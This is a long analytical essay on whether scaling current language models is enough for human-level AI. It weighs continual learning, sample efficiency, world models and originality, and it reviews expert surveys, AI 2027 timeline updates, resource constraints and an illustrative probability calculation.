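An early prediction by Marcus shows how much the answer depends on what counts as a new technique. In 2022 Laura Ruis and colleagues tested whether language models understand implied meaning, for example that "I wore gloves" can mean no in answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?" Marcus argued that levelling off at 80% on even one important task might mean "game over for scaling", and that AGI could then require "a real paradigm shift". Ruis and colleagues later found that models trained on individual instructions did far better than the others, and that GPT-4 matched the average person when prompted to reason step by step. Scale alone had not been enough, but instruction training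 and step-by-step prompting are much smaller changes than the paradigm shift Marcus had in mind.

### Marcus on harnesses and Amodei on compute

Marcus now says that harnesses are the hybrid AI he called for, since they combine a neural network with explicit, rule-following software. He has a point, because the software that checked Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis manipulates symbols by fixed rules, and so do the programs that determine whether a model has earned a reward in training. There would have been much less progress without them.

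In 2022 Marcus wanted symbol manipulation to make up for neural networks' weakness at reasoning, but in today's harnesses the network does most of the reasoning, while ordinary software runs its commands, stores its notes and checks its results. Better networks also improve results without any change to the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 shows.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds nearly the opposite view. In 2017 he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and in February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still believed it. He thinks clever techniques matter little compared with a short list of basics, including computing power, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working as training grows. He regards reinforcement learning as another such objective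 and sees no break between it and pretraining.

Amodei's hypothesis is hard to refute because the items on his list are so broad. Reasoning models are evidence for it if reinforcement learning is just one more objective, but they support Marcus if it is a new method. If the list included every objective that turned out to work, no discovery could count against the hypothesis. "Quality of data" can also cover many clever techniques.

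According to an estimate that Mollick and Marcus argued over in 2024, better methods improved models each year by as much as a 2.8-fold increase in compute would have. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in leading training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better methods therefore supplied roughly two fifths of the combined gain. That share seems too large to fit the claim that methods hardly matter, though the estimate for methods mostly predates reasoning models and doesn't show whether the gains came from many small refinements or a few large ideas.

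### Continual learning

These figures don't show whether models lack an ability that neither compute nor refinements will supply. The candidate researchers have discussed most in 2026 is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a model has gone into use. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before release. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, gives the example of someone who writes a paper with a language model and has to supply that paper again when they want to write a follow-up. Many chatbots can keep notes, but the network that reads them stays the same.

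In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) gives some of the argument he withheld in 2023. He imagines a reinforcement-learning program that learns the video game Breakout from scratch, adjusting its parameters over a million steps. Someone trains a transformer to imitate the record of its moves, then freezes the transformer so that its own parameters no longer change. To keep improving as the original would, the transformer would have to work out what millions of further adjustments would do to a different network. An ideal imitator that could search through all possible computer programs would find the learning program and run it, but a real transformer can only learn what its own layers can compute.

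His second thought experiment is closer to how people use LLMs. If a developer removed everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several textbooks on the subject in the trained model's prompt, Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that went beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A student can build up this knowledge because her brain changes as she studies, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense by the fourth. The model's parameters do not change as it reads the textbooks.

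The main technical question is how many steps of understanding a model can take one after another. To produce each token, a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers. A reasoning model gets around this limit by feeding the tokens it writes back into the first layer. One commenter argued that a model could therefore write itself an explanation of matrices, use it to understand eigenvectors, and build up a subject gradually. Reinforcement learning could reward the most useful notes. Byrnes replied that such notes are just a few more pages of textbook, and that the model reads them with "fresh eyes" each time.

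Written tokens can carry only a little information from a model's top layers back to the bottom. With 100,000 possible tokens, each one carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, so 10,000 tokens of notes can carry at most about 21 kilobytes. Training, by comparison, can change gigabytes of parameters. But 21 kilobytes can hold several chapters of compressed text, and people have passed on whole theories in less. This limit means that notes can't replace training in general, but we can't infer from it how many new ideas they can support.

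Another commenter asked whether Byrnes would have said ten years ago that no transformer could do eight hours of an expert's work, since that also involves learning. Byrnes answered that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour tasks by recombining what they knew, without learning anything. That may be right, but it makes his position hard to test with ordinary benchmarks, because he can attribute any success to recombination.

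Commenters also cited experiments in which transformers had apparently learned to learn by imitation. In one, a network trained on the learning history of a game-playing agent seemed to outperform the agent. Byrnes pointed out that the published graph covered only the early part of the agent's training, so the network might have copied better play from later on. The commenter agreed that he had misread the graph, but thought the research showed some transfer to unfamiliar tasks. A proper test would cut off the training record while the agent was still improving and check whether the network went on to surpass it.

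The best recent evidence against Byrnes is the Riemann proof. Claude had to build on long chains of intermediate results that could not have been in its training data, although Alpöge was there to guide it. Byrnes had written months earlier that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs were not producing useful new conceptual frames, and specialists can't yet say whether this proof is an exception. The linear algebra experiment would be more informative, but nobody has run it. A university could try it with a small model and a narrower subject.

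Even if Byrnes is right, his argument covers only models with frozen parameters, and developers can change the parameters through further training. The old objection to this was catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new task destroys its skill at earlier ones. Lampinen argues that scale has greatly reduced this problem. Larger networks have more room to keep tasks apart, and pretrained ones forget less than those trained from scratch. Companies already train one model in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

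The remaining problem, in his view, is getting a model to apply what it learned in one conversation to later, different work. Researchers have several partial solutions. A model can write notes and retrieve them later, or generate further examples from a document and train on those. It can also learn to give the same answers without a document as it would give with it. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI published a faster version of this last method, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to the model's parameters. Lampinen thinks a combination of existing methods might be enough, and that the obstacles are often practical, such as the cost of keeping a separate set of parameters for every user. He also thinks something more basic may have to change, because today's models have one system for learning within a conversation and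 a separate one for training, while an animal's memory works across every timescale.

Byrnes does not consider Sakana's method real continual learning, which he takes to mean building whole new ways of understanding, as a 15-year-old does on the way to becoming an expert at 35. But he expects someone to invent it eventually, and he says he is not arguing in his post that LLMs can't reach superintelligence. Another commenter suggested that AI research may not need this kind of learning, since statistics, computer science and machine learning already have well-developed concepts. Amodei similarly thinks longer prompts may be enough for much of what people want from continual learning.

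### Learning from few examples

In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that an age of research was now returning. He thinks the basic problem is that models generalise much worse than people. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but has a less impressive career than a talented friend who practised for 100 hours.

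Large language models learn from far more language than people do. Researchers who study language acquisition estimate that a 13-year-old has heard or read fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as much.

Reinforcement learning is also an inefficient way to extract information. When a model attempts a long task and learns only whether it passed, the most it can learn from the result, in bits, is:

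H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is its chance of success. At 50%, each attempt yields at most one bit of information, and at 1% the average is 0.08 bits, however many thousand tokens the attempt took. A person who fails usually has some idea of where things went wrong. Sutskever thinks that people also have a better sense, perhaps connected with emotion, of how well they are doing partway through a task, and that they learn from it long before the final result.

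Amodei replies that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain, and one person's learning, so it shouldn't be compared with a childhood. A trained model can then pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Sutskever, who had already considered this comparison, grants that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily. But he says mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to explain how people learn them, and people learn them from little data too.

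ARC-AGI-3 is the best test so far, and with OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful person on nearly every level. So a current model can learn a small game with fixed rules as quickly as people, at least after training that may have included many similar games. This weakens Sutskever's claim about learning within a task, but it doesn't answer his claim about training, because models still train on thousands of practice problems first.

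Whether this inefficiency matters depends on the work. A company can afford to train one model very inefficiently if millions of customers then use copies of it. Inefficiency is a more serious problem when there are few examples to learn from, as with a rare disease or one firm's undocumented software.

### Models of the physical world

LeCun thinks that LLMs learn from the wrong material. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models, systems that predict what will happen in an environment and what would change if they acted. In his lectures he compares a child's eyes with an LLM's reading. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

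16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

A large LLM trains on perhaps 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, drawn from nearly all the useful text on the internet. A small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes. LeCun concludes that text alone can't lead to human-level intelligence.

Bytes are a poor measure of what anyone learns, though, because most of what a child sees is almost identical to what she saw a moment before. People who are blind from birth grow up to reason as well as anyone else, so vision on that scale can't be essential. But they do learn about space by touching things and moving around, which LLMs don't.

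LeCun also objects to the way current models predict. Nobody can predict where every leaf on a tree will be in the next frame of a video, and a model built to do so will waste its capacity. His alternative predicts an abstract summary of the next scene, leaving out details that can't be known. Meta tested this approach in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which was trained on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could then control robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data, picking objects up and putting them elsewhere. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks were simple.

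The Remote Labor Index shows most clearly how far LLMs have progressed without LeCun's method. GPT-5.5's bathroom design included a misshapen 3D model, as one would expect from a system with no stable idea of the space. Yet the best score on the index's projects, many of which involve 3D models, animation and design, has risen steeply since. Leading models now train on images as well as text, so they are no longer the text-only systems that LeCun's byte count describes. A weak grasp of physical space would matter a great deal for robots but little for proving theorems.

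It is also debatable whether world models would depart from scaling. LeCun's systems are large neural networks that learn by making predictions from huge datasets. If they succeed, he will have been right about LLMs, but people who use "scaling" loosely will also count the result as a success for scaling.

### Originality beyond known patterns

The most ambitious claim is that LLMs can rearrange what people already know but can't go beyond it. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, argued for a version of this in "A Bear Case", a March 2025 LessWrong post. He expected reinforcement learning to bring gains in mathematics and programming, where software can check the results, but he didn't expect those gains to spread to open-ended autonomous work or real innovation.

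Ord made the idea more precise in a 2024 paper on what he calls hyperpolation. Interpolation estimates values between known points, and extrapolation continues past them in the same direction. Hyperpolation estimates values in a direction in which the known points don't vary. Suppose every measurement comes from a straight street running east to west, and the reading x kilometres east or west of the town hall is always x. Estimating the reading at a point 3 kilometres east and 4 kilometres north of the town hall would require hyperpolation.

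| Rule | Reading on the street | Reading 3 km east, 4 km north |
|---|---|---|
| Distance east or west only | x | 3 |
| Straight-line distance | x | 5 |
| Distance along a grid of streets | x | 7 |

All three rules fit every measurement perfectly, so more data from the street can't help choose between them. Someone who realises that the readings are distances from the town hall might pick 5. Riemann did something similar when he extended the zeta function from ordinary numbers to complex ones, where a strong smoothness requirement allows only one extension.

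Pretraining teaches a model to predict text like the text it has seen, so it gives the model no direct reason to go beyond familiar ideas. Reinforcement learning can reward a new idea only after the model happens to produce it. But the training data covers so many subjects that an approach missing from one field may be familiar in another. A mathematician who brings a method from geometry into number theory gets credit for originality, and nothing in current training prevents a model from doing the same.

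Ruthenis's forecast has held up fairly well in outline. In November 2026 METR found that none of the AI tests models had designed for it were useful, and OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the ideas behind its models. The mathematical results are harder to reconcile with the stronger claim. If Claude's share of the Riemann proof turns out to be recombination, then recombination can achieve a great deal, and the claim that models can't go beyond it becomes less important for forecasts. People don't hyperpolate often either, and most researchers have useful careers without inventing a new kind of object.

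### How long a new method would take

Suppose one of these ingredients really is missing. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that AGI could still come soon. He lists the main discoveries behind today's LLMs, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning in about 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to long reasoning in 2024. He then applies Lindy's Law, the rule he used for the METR trend. If the last advance of some size came *a* years ago, the chance of another within the next *t* years is:

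P = t / (a + t)

The chance reaches 25% when t is a third of a, and 50% when t equals a.

| Size of advance needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| As large as deep learning | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years |

His second argument is that leading laboratories have little incentive to take risks on other methods while LLMs keep improving. If scaling stalled, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already had, and then progress would resume from where it had stopped. A new method would also spread faster than the transformer did, because the computers to run it on already exist.

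The history supports part of this. In every recent case somebody had demonstrated the method well before the industry needed it:

| Method | Early demonstration | Product that brought it into wide use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 years |
| Training on human preferences | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 years |
| Long reasoning | Step-by-step prompting, 2022 | o1, 2024 | Nearly 3 years |

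Long reasoning goes back even further. Noam Brown built poker programs before he worked on o1 at OpenAI. According to *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?*, he told an audience that letting one of them think for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. OpenAI had long reasoning almost ready as a replacement when gains from pretraining began to disappoint in 2024.

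OpenAI, however, was already working on reasoning in 2023, without waiting for progress to stall. The Google researchers who invented the transformer wanted to train translation systems faster, and preference training came from people working on AI safety. Laboratories evidently pursue new methods while the old ones still work, so any alternative known today has probably had some attention already. The few months of confusion would be enough only if an alternative were nearly ready to use.

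Lindy's Law also gives different answers depending on which event one counts from. Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, so the search for networks that can keep learning is at least 37 years old. If the rule applies to the age of an unsolved problem, the chance of a solution reaches 25% only after another 12 years. Alexander counts from the last success, but someone more pessimistic could just as reasonably count from the first failure. His list also contains a gap of more than 40 years between the multilayer network of 1967 and modern deep learning. A forecaster using the rule in 1970 would have given a wait that long a 7% chance.

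Alexander thinks progress should be faster than the rule suggests, because far more people now work on AI and AI is starting to help. He seems right about the direction, though nobody knows how much harder the remaining problems are. People who believe something is missing don't necessarily expect a long wait. Ruthenis guessed 5 to 15 years, and Sutskever gave 5 to 20 for a system that learns as well as a person. A missing technique is a reason to expect some delay and more uncertainty, but not to rule out human-level AI in the 2030s.

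### What surveys and panels of experts think

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report that included a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Of those who answered a question about "scaling up current AI approaches", 76% thought it was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The survey question did not ask when AGI would arrive, although people often cite the result as evidence that most respondents doubted it would come soon. It also left respondents to decide what "current approaches" meant. Someone who thought that pretraining had to be combined with reinforcement learning could have answered "unlikely" while expecting AGI within five years. The survey predates most of the evidence about reasoning models, so the same people might answer differently now.

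Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The latest panel, in 2026, had 12 members, including Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker, and was chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel thinks scaling drove the main advances of the past five years, but that new high-quality data is now running short and computing power for leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

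That headline makes the panel sound more pessimistic than it was. According to the list of conclusions in Smith (2026), *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the panel also calls the recent pace of AI development unprecedented and expects the next five years to be just as surprising if that pace continues. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) found in April that AI capability was not levelling off. The two are compatible because the panel was mainly describing where future gains would come from, while the AI Index covered the gains so far.

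The panel may have dismissed pretraining too early, since OpenAI's perplexity figures show improvements for 2026. The panel also defines scaling strictly, treating longer reasoning as a shift away from scaling. Amodei could accept nearly all the panel's predictions for the next five years and still call those developments scaling.

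## What this implies for forecasts of human-level AI

The delay that a missing technique would cause depends on what an AI must be able to do to count as human-level. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can still give dates decades apart if they define human-level AI differently.

### Three bars

The lowest bar for human-level AI is matching an average person's overall performance across many kinds of cognitive work. Strong skills make up for weak ones, so a system that proves theorems but writes dull stories could pass. A middle bar is doing most paid desk work as well as a typical professional. AI can lag in a few occupations without delaying the date it reaches this bar.

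The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of the institute's standing panel, sets a much higher bar for AGI. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so the bar doesn't rise if people get better with AI's help.

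Suppose there are ten equally large kinds of desk work, and AI overtakes the 90th-percentile professional in two of them in 2027, two in 2028, two in 2029, and one each in 2030, 2031, 2033 and 2045. AI can then do most desk work at that level by 2029, but not all of it until 2045. The 2045 date depends only on the last kind of work, so it would stay the same even if AI overtook professionals in the other nine by 2027.

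The institute's 10% allowance only covers weaknesses that affect a small part of each job. If models never learned to write good fiction, AI could miss this threshold for that reason alone, because writing fiction is most of a novelist's job.

### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of the milestones it forecasts is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company has when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Another is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

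Metaculus has a question about when the "first general AI system" will arrive. To count, a single system must pass a long conversation test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car with a robot. Because of the model car requirement, weak robotics could delay the date even if AI had overtaken people at all desk work.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
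| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 90th-percentile bar | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | 90th-percentile bar | 2050, if before 2100 |

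The last two dates apply only if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median expert gave that an 80% chance. If it does happen, the chances are 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60% by those years, so the overall median falls in the late 2050s.

The panel also expects progress to slow sharply, judging by its answers about METR's chart. The Forecasting Research Institute told panelists that the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months, METR's long-run rate. But the median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030, which means doubling only about every two and a half to three years after 2026. Panelists might have had reasons to expect that slowdown, but medians from separate questions may not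 form one consistent forecast.

The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. That may not hold, because Amodei called on the industry in September to improve AI more slowly, as KSL reported. The group does expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, and it told a reader that this is partly why its forecast has a long tail of late dates. Forecasters on Metaculus give a single date that has to allow for every kind of delay, including deliberate ones.

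### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, at which a company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. Their simplest method starts from how many times faster AI makes programmers, and assumes that this number minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate:

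months remaining = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Here U₀ is the present speed-up, U₁ is the speed-up at the milestone and D is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's best guesses were 2, 20 and 5, which put the milestone 21 months away. The 3.5-month doubling time that the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff would shorten that to 15 months. With the 5-month doubling time but a present speed-up of only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, it would be 44 months. Uncertainty about how much AI helps today can therefore move the date by about two years.

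The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of its authors, lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unforeseen problems. Eli Lifland, another author, also moved his forecast later, partly because the model doesn't account for the possibility that companies will run short of good training data.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their view in November because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they took it to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of this speedup by November below 4%. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February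 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Lifland's own median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that report, explains why a doubling of progress would mean so much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that progress comes from training compute and from better methods. If methods normally supply a share s of it, and compute grows no faster than before, then doubling the total requires methods to improve m times as fast:

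m = (1 + s) / s

With s between a half and two thirds, m is between 3 and 2.5. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, speeding up methods by a factor of m with no extra compute takes m² times the effective labour, or six to nine times as much. Cotra allows for a wider range and for ideas getting harder to find, and estimates that it takes about ten times the effective labour. That is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported, and AI would then be doing the equivalent of most of the research labour. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

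All this depends heavily on METR's estimate. A result with a probability below 4% under a model may mean that the model was wrong, but the measurement may also be too high. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of only 1.24, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Zvi says Greenblatt had expected for the year. METR also writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The extrapolations are not independent checks, since most of them use data from Anthropic.

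The report was still good reason to move dates forward, since METR considered a true factor of 3 about as plausible as 1.3. But filtering the model as if the factor were known to be 1.7 makes the forecast look more certain than is justified by the data. Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

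### Money, power, chips and data

Other forecasters expect a shortage of resources to slow progress later this decade. Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027.

One reason to expect this is that expanding reinforcement learning added little to total training compute only while it was small. When it used a hundredth as much compute as pretraining, making it ten times larger raised the total by 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Longer reasoning also uses more compute for every answer.

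The resources used to train the largest models can't grow at recent rates for long. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, if the largest run cost $1 billion in 2026, the largest would cost $33 billion in 2030 and $2.6 trillion in 2035. Power plants and chip factories also take years to build, and developers have enlarged their training sets far faster than people write new text.

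Epoch AI also provided the main evidence that these limits are some way off. In another 2024 analysis, it estimated that power, chips and data would allow a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030. That is roughly 3.7-fold growth a year from GPT-4's release, a little below the recent four- to fivefold. The analysis shows only that such a run is feasible, not that companies would be willing to pay for it. It also doesn't cover the 2030s, when the cost problem becomes much worse.

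Slower growth in compute would not stop progress. Suppose spending on training eventually grows by only 10% a year, while chips provide 40% more computing per dollar each year. Compute then grows 1.54-fold a year instead of about 4.5-fold. If better methods keep adding the equivalent of a 2.8-fold increase, as one estimate had it before reasoning models, the combined rate on a logarithmic scale is:

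(ln 1.54 + ln 2.8) / (ln 4.5 + ln 2.8) = 0.58

Progress would slow to 58% of its former pace. The slowdown would be worse if a lack of compute for experiments also held back new methods, and milder if AI research agents made better methods easier to find, as they may already be doing at Anthropic.

### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often expected too little of AI on specific tests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 forecasters spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks and AI (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025.

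The institute's newer panel made a similar error. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that implies about 6% for the first year, and the Riemann proof arrived within about a year. The panel's forecast for December 2026 on METR's chart was nearly out of date before the survey closed. On 8 May METR added a model with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

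Even good forecasters will sometimes see events they gave a 6% chance happen, but these errors all went in the same direction. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040.

By contrast, the best-known public predictions have mostly expected too much too soon. Of the five that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled by September, four were wrong. AI did not make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and by the end of 2025 it was not writing 90% of code, had not become smarter than any human, and had not joined the workforce as agents in the way Altman had predicted. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, which are more likely to be extreme, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

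*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, experts expected somewhat slower progress, and company leaders expected slightly faster progress. What company leaders expected in six months mostly took six to 18 months. Todd says his own March 2025 forecast was also too slow. His finding is compatible with the ledger's, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, even though it is more accurate than one that is off by ten years.

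*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it made many dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, progress that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 in reality. According to Lifland in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The forecast was therefore somewhat too fast, but much nearer than most. In November the group judged that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

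The authors are assessing their own work, and their result depends on what they count. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do at 80% success. Different ways of timing tasks could explain a factor of ten, but not the whole discrepancy.

Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate benchmark scores and to expect AI to affect jobs too soon. Human-level AI depends on both abilities and their use in real work, so forecasts of it should correct for both errors.

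### An illustrative calculation

The following forecast is an illustration with invented inputs. It uses the middle bar, most paid desk work at the level of a typical professional, and starts from the end of 2026. Let p be the probability that current methods are enough, counting larger training runs, more reinforcement learning and ordinary refinements. F₁ is the chance that AI passes the bar by a given year if they are enough, and F₂ is the chance if someone has to find a new method:

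P = p × F₁ + (1 − p) × F₂

The starting value of p is 50%. F₁ is 50% by the end of 2030, 80% by 2035 and 90% by 2040. F₂ uses Lindy's Law to estimate when an advance as large as the transformer, which is nine years old, will arrive, then adds four years to turn the discovery into a finished system. This makes F₂ 0% by 2030, 36% by 2035 and 53% by 2040. The 0% is too low, because some laboratory may already have a suitable method.

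The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 58% | 71% |
| p is 20% | 10% | 45% | 60% |
| p is 80% | 40% | 71% | 83% |
| F₁ is slower (20%, 50%, 70%) | 10% | 43% | 61% |
| F₁ is faster (80%, 95%, 98%) | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| The new method is as hard to find as one sought for 37 years | 25% | 46% | 56% |
| The new method is no larger an advance than long reasoning | 25% | 76% | 87% |

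The 2030 forecast depends on whether current methods are enough (p) and how fast they improve (F₁). By 2040, the difficulty of finding a new method matters most. It moves the result by 31 points, compared with 23 for p and 14 for F₁. Widening the range for any input would make that input look more important, but the pattern makes sense because, if current methods are enough, they will probably have succeeded by 2040 at almost any plausible speed. Most of the remaining doubt is therefore about what happens if they aren't enough.

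Requiring AI to do every kind of desk work, instead of most of it, changes the results about as much. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI can't do one occupation's work until ten years after it can do most desk work, and a 70% chance that it reaches both thresholds at the same time. The chance that AI can do every kind of desk work by 2035 is then 41%, compared with 58% for most desk work.

### What a plateau or a fast year would change

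The same numbers show how much a forecaster should learn from a plateau in LLMs. Suppose that benchmark scores had a 40% chance of levelling off next year if current methods were not enough, and a 10% chance if they were. A plateau would then lower p from 50% to 20%:

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

With p at 20%, the chance of human-level AI by 2030 falls from 25% to 10%, but the chance by 2040 falls only from 71% to 60%. The plateau makes it less likely that LLMs will reach human level, but other approaches still could.

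The cause of the plateau would matter too. If companies had run short of money or power, cheaper chips would eventually allow the next step, so F₁ should move later and p should hardly change. If scores stopped rising while compute kept growing, that would be much stronger evidence that the method had reached its limit.

Another fast year would raise p less than a plateau would lower it. Under the same assumptions, scores would keep rising 90% of the time if current methods were enough and 60% if they weren't. A rise would therefore lift p from 50% to 60%, and the chance of human-level AI by 2030 from 25% to 30%. A fast year should also move F₁ earlier, but only to the extent that the benchmarks measure the skills current models still need to reach the bar.

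A forecaster would learn more from progress on a known weakness, such as designing new tests of AI. Suppose next year's models had a 60% chance of producing useful designs if current methods were enough for human-level AI, but only a 10% chance if they weren't. Seeing useful designs would then raise the probability that current methods are enough from 50% to 86%.
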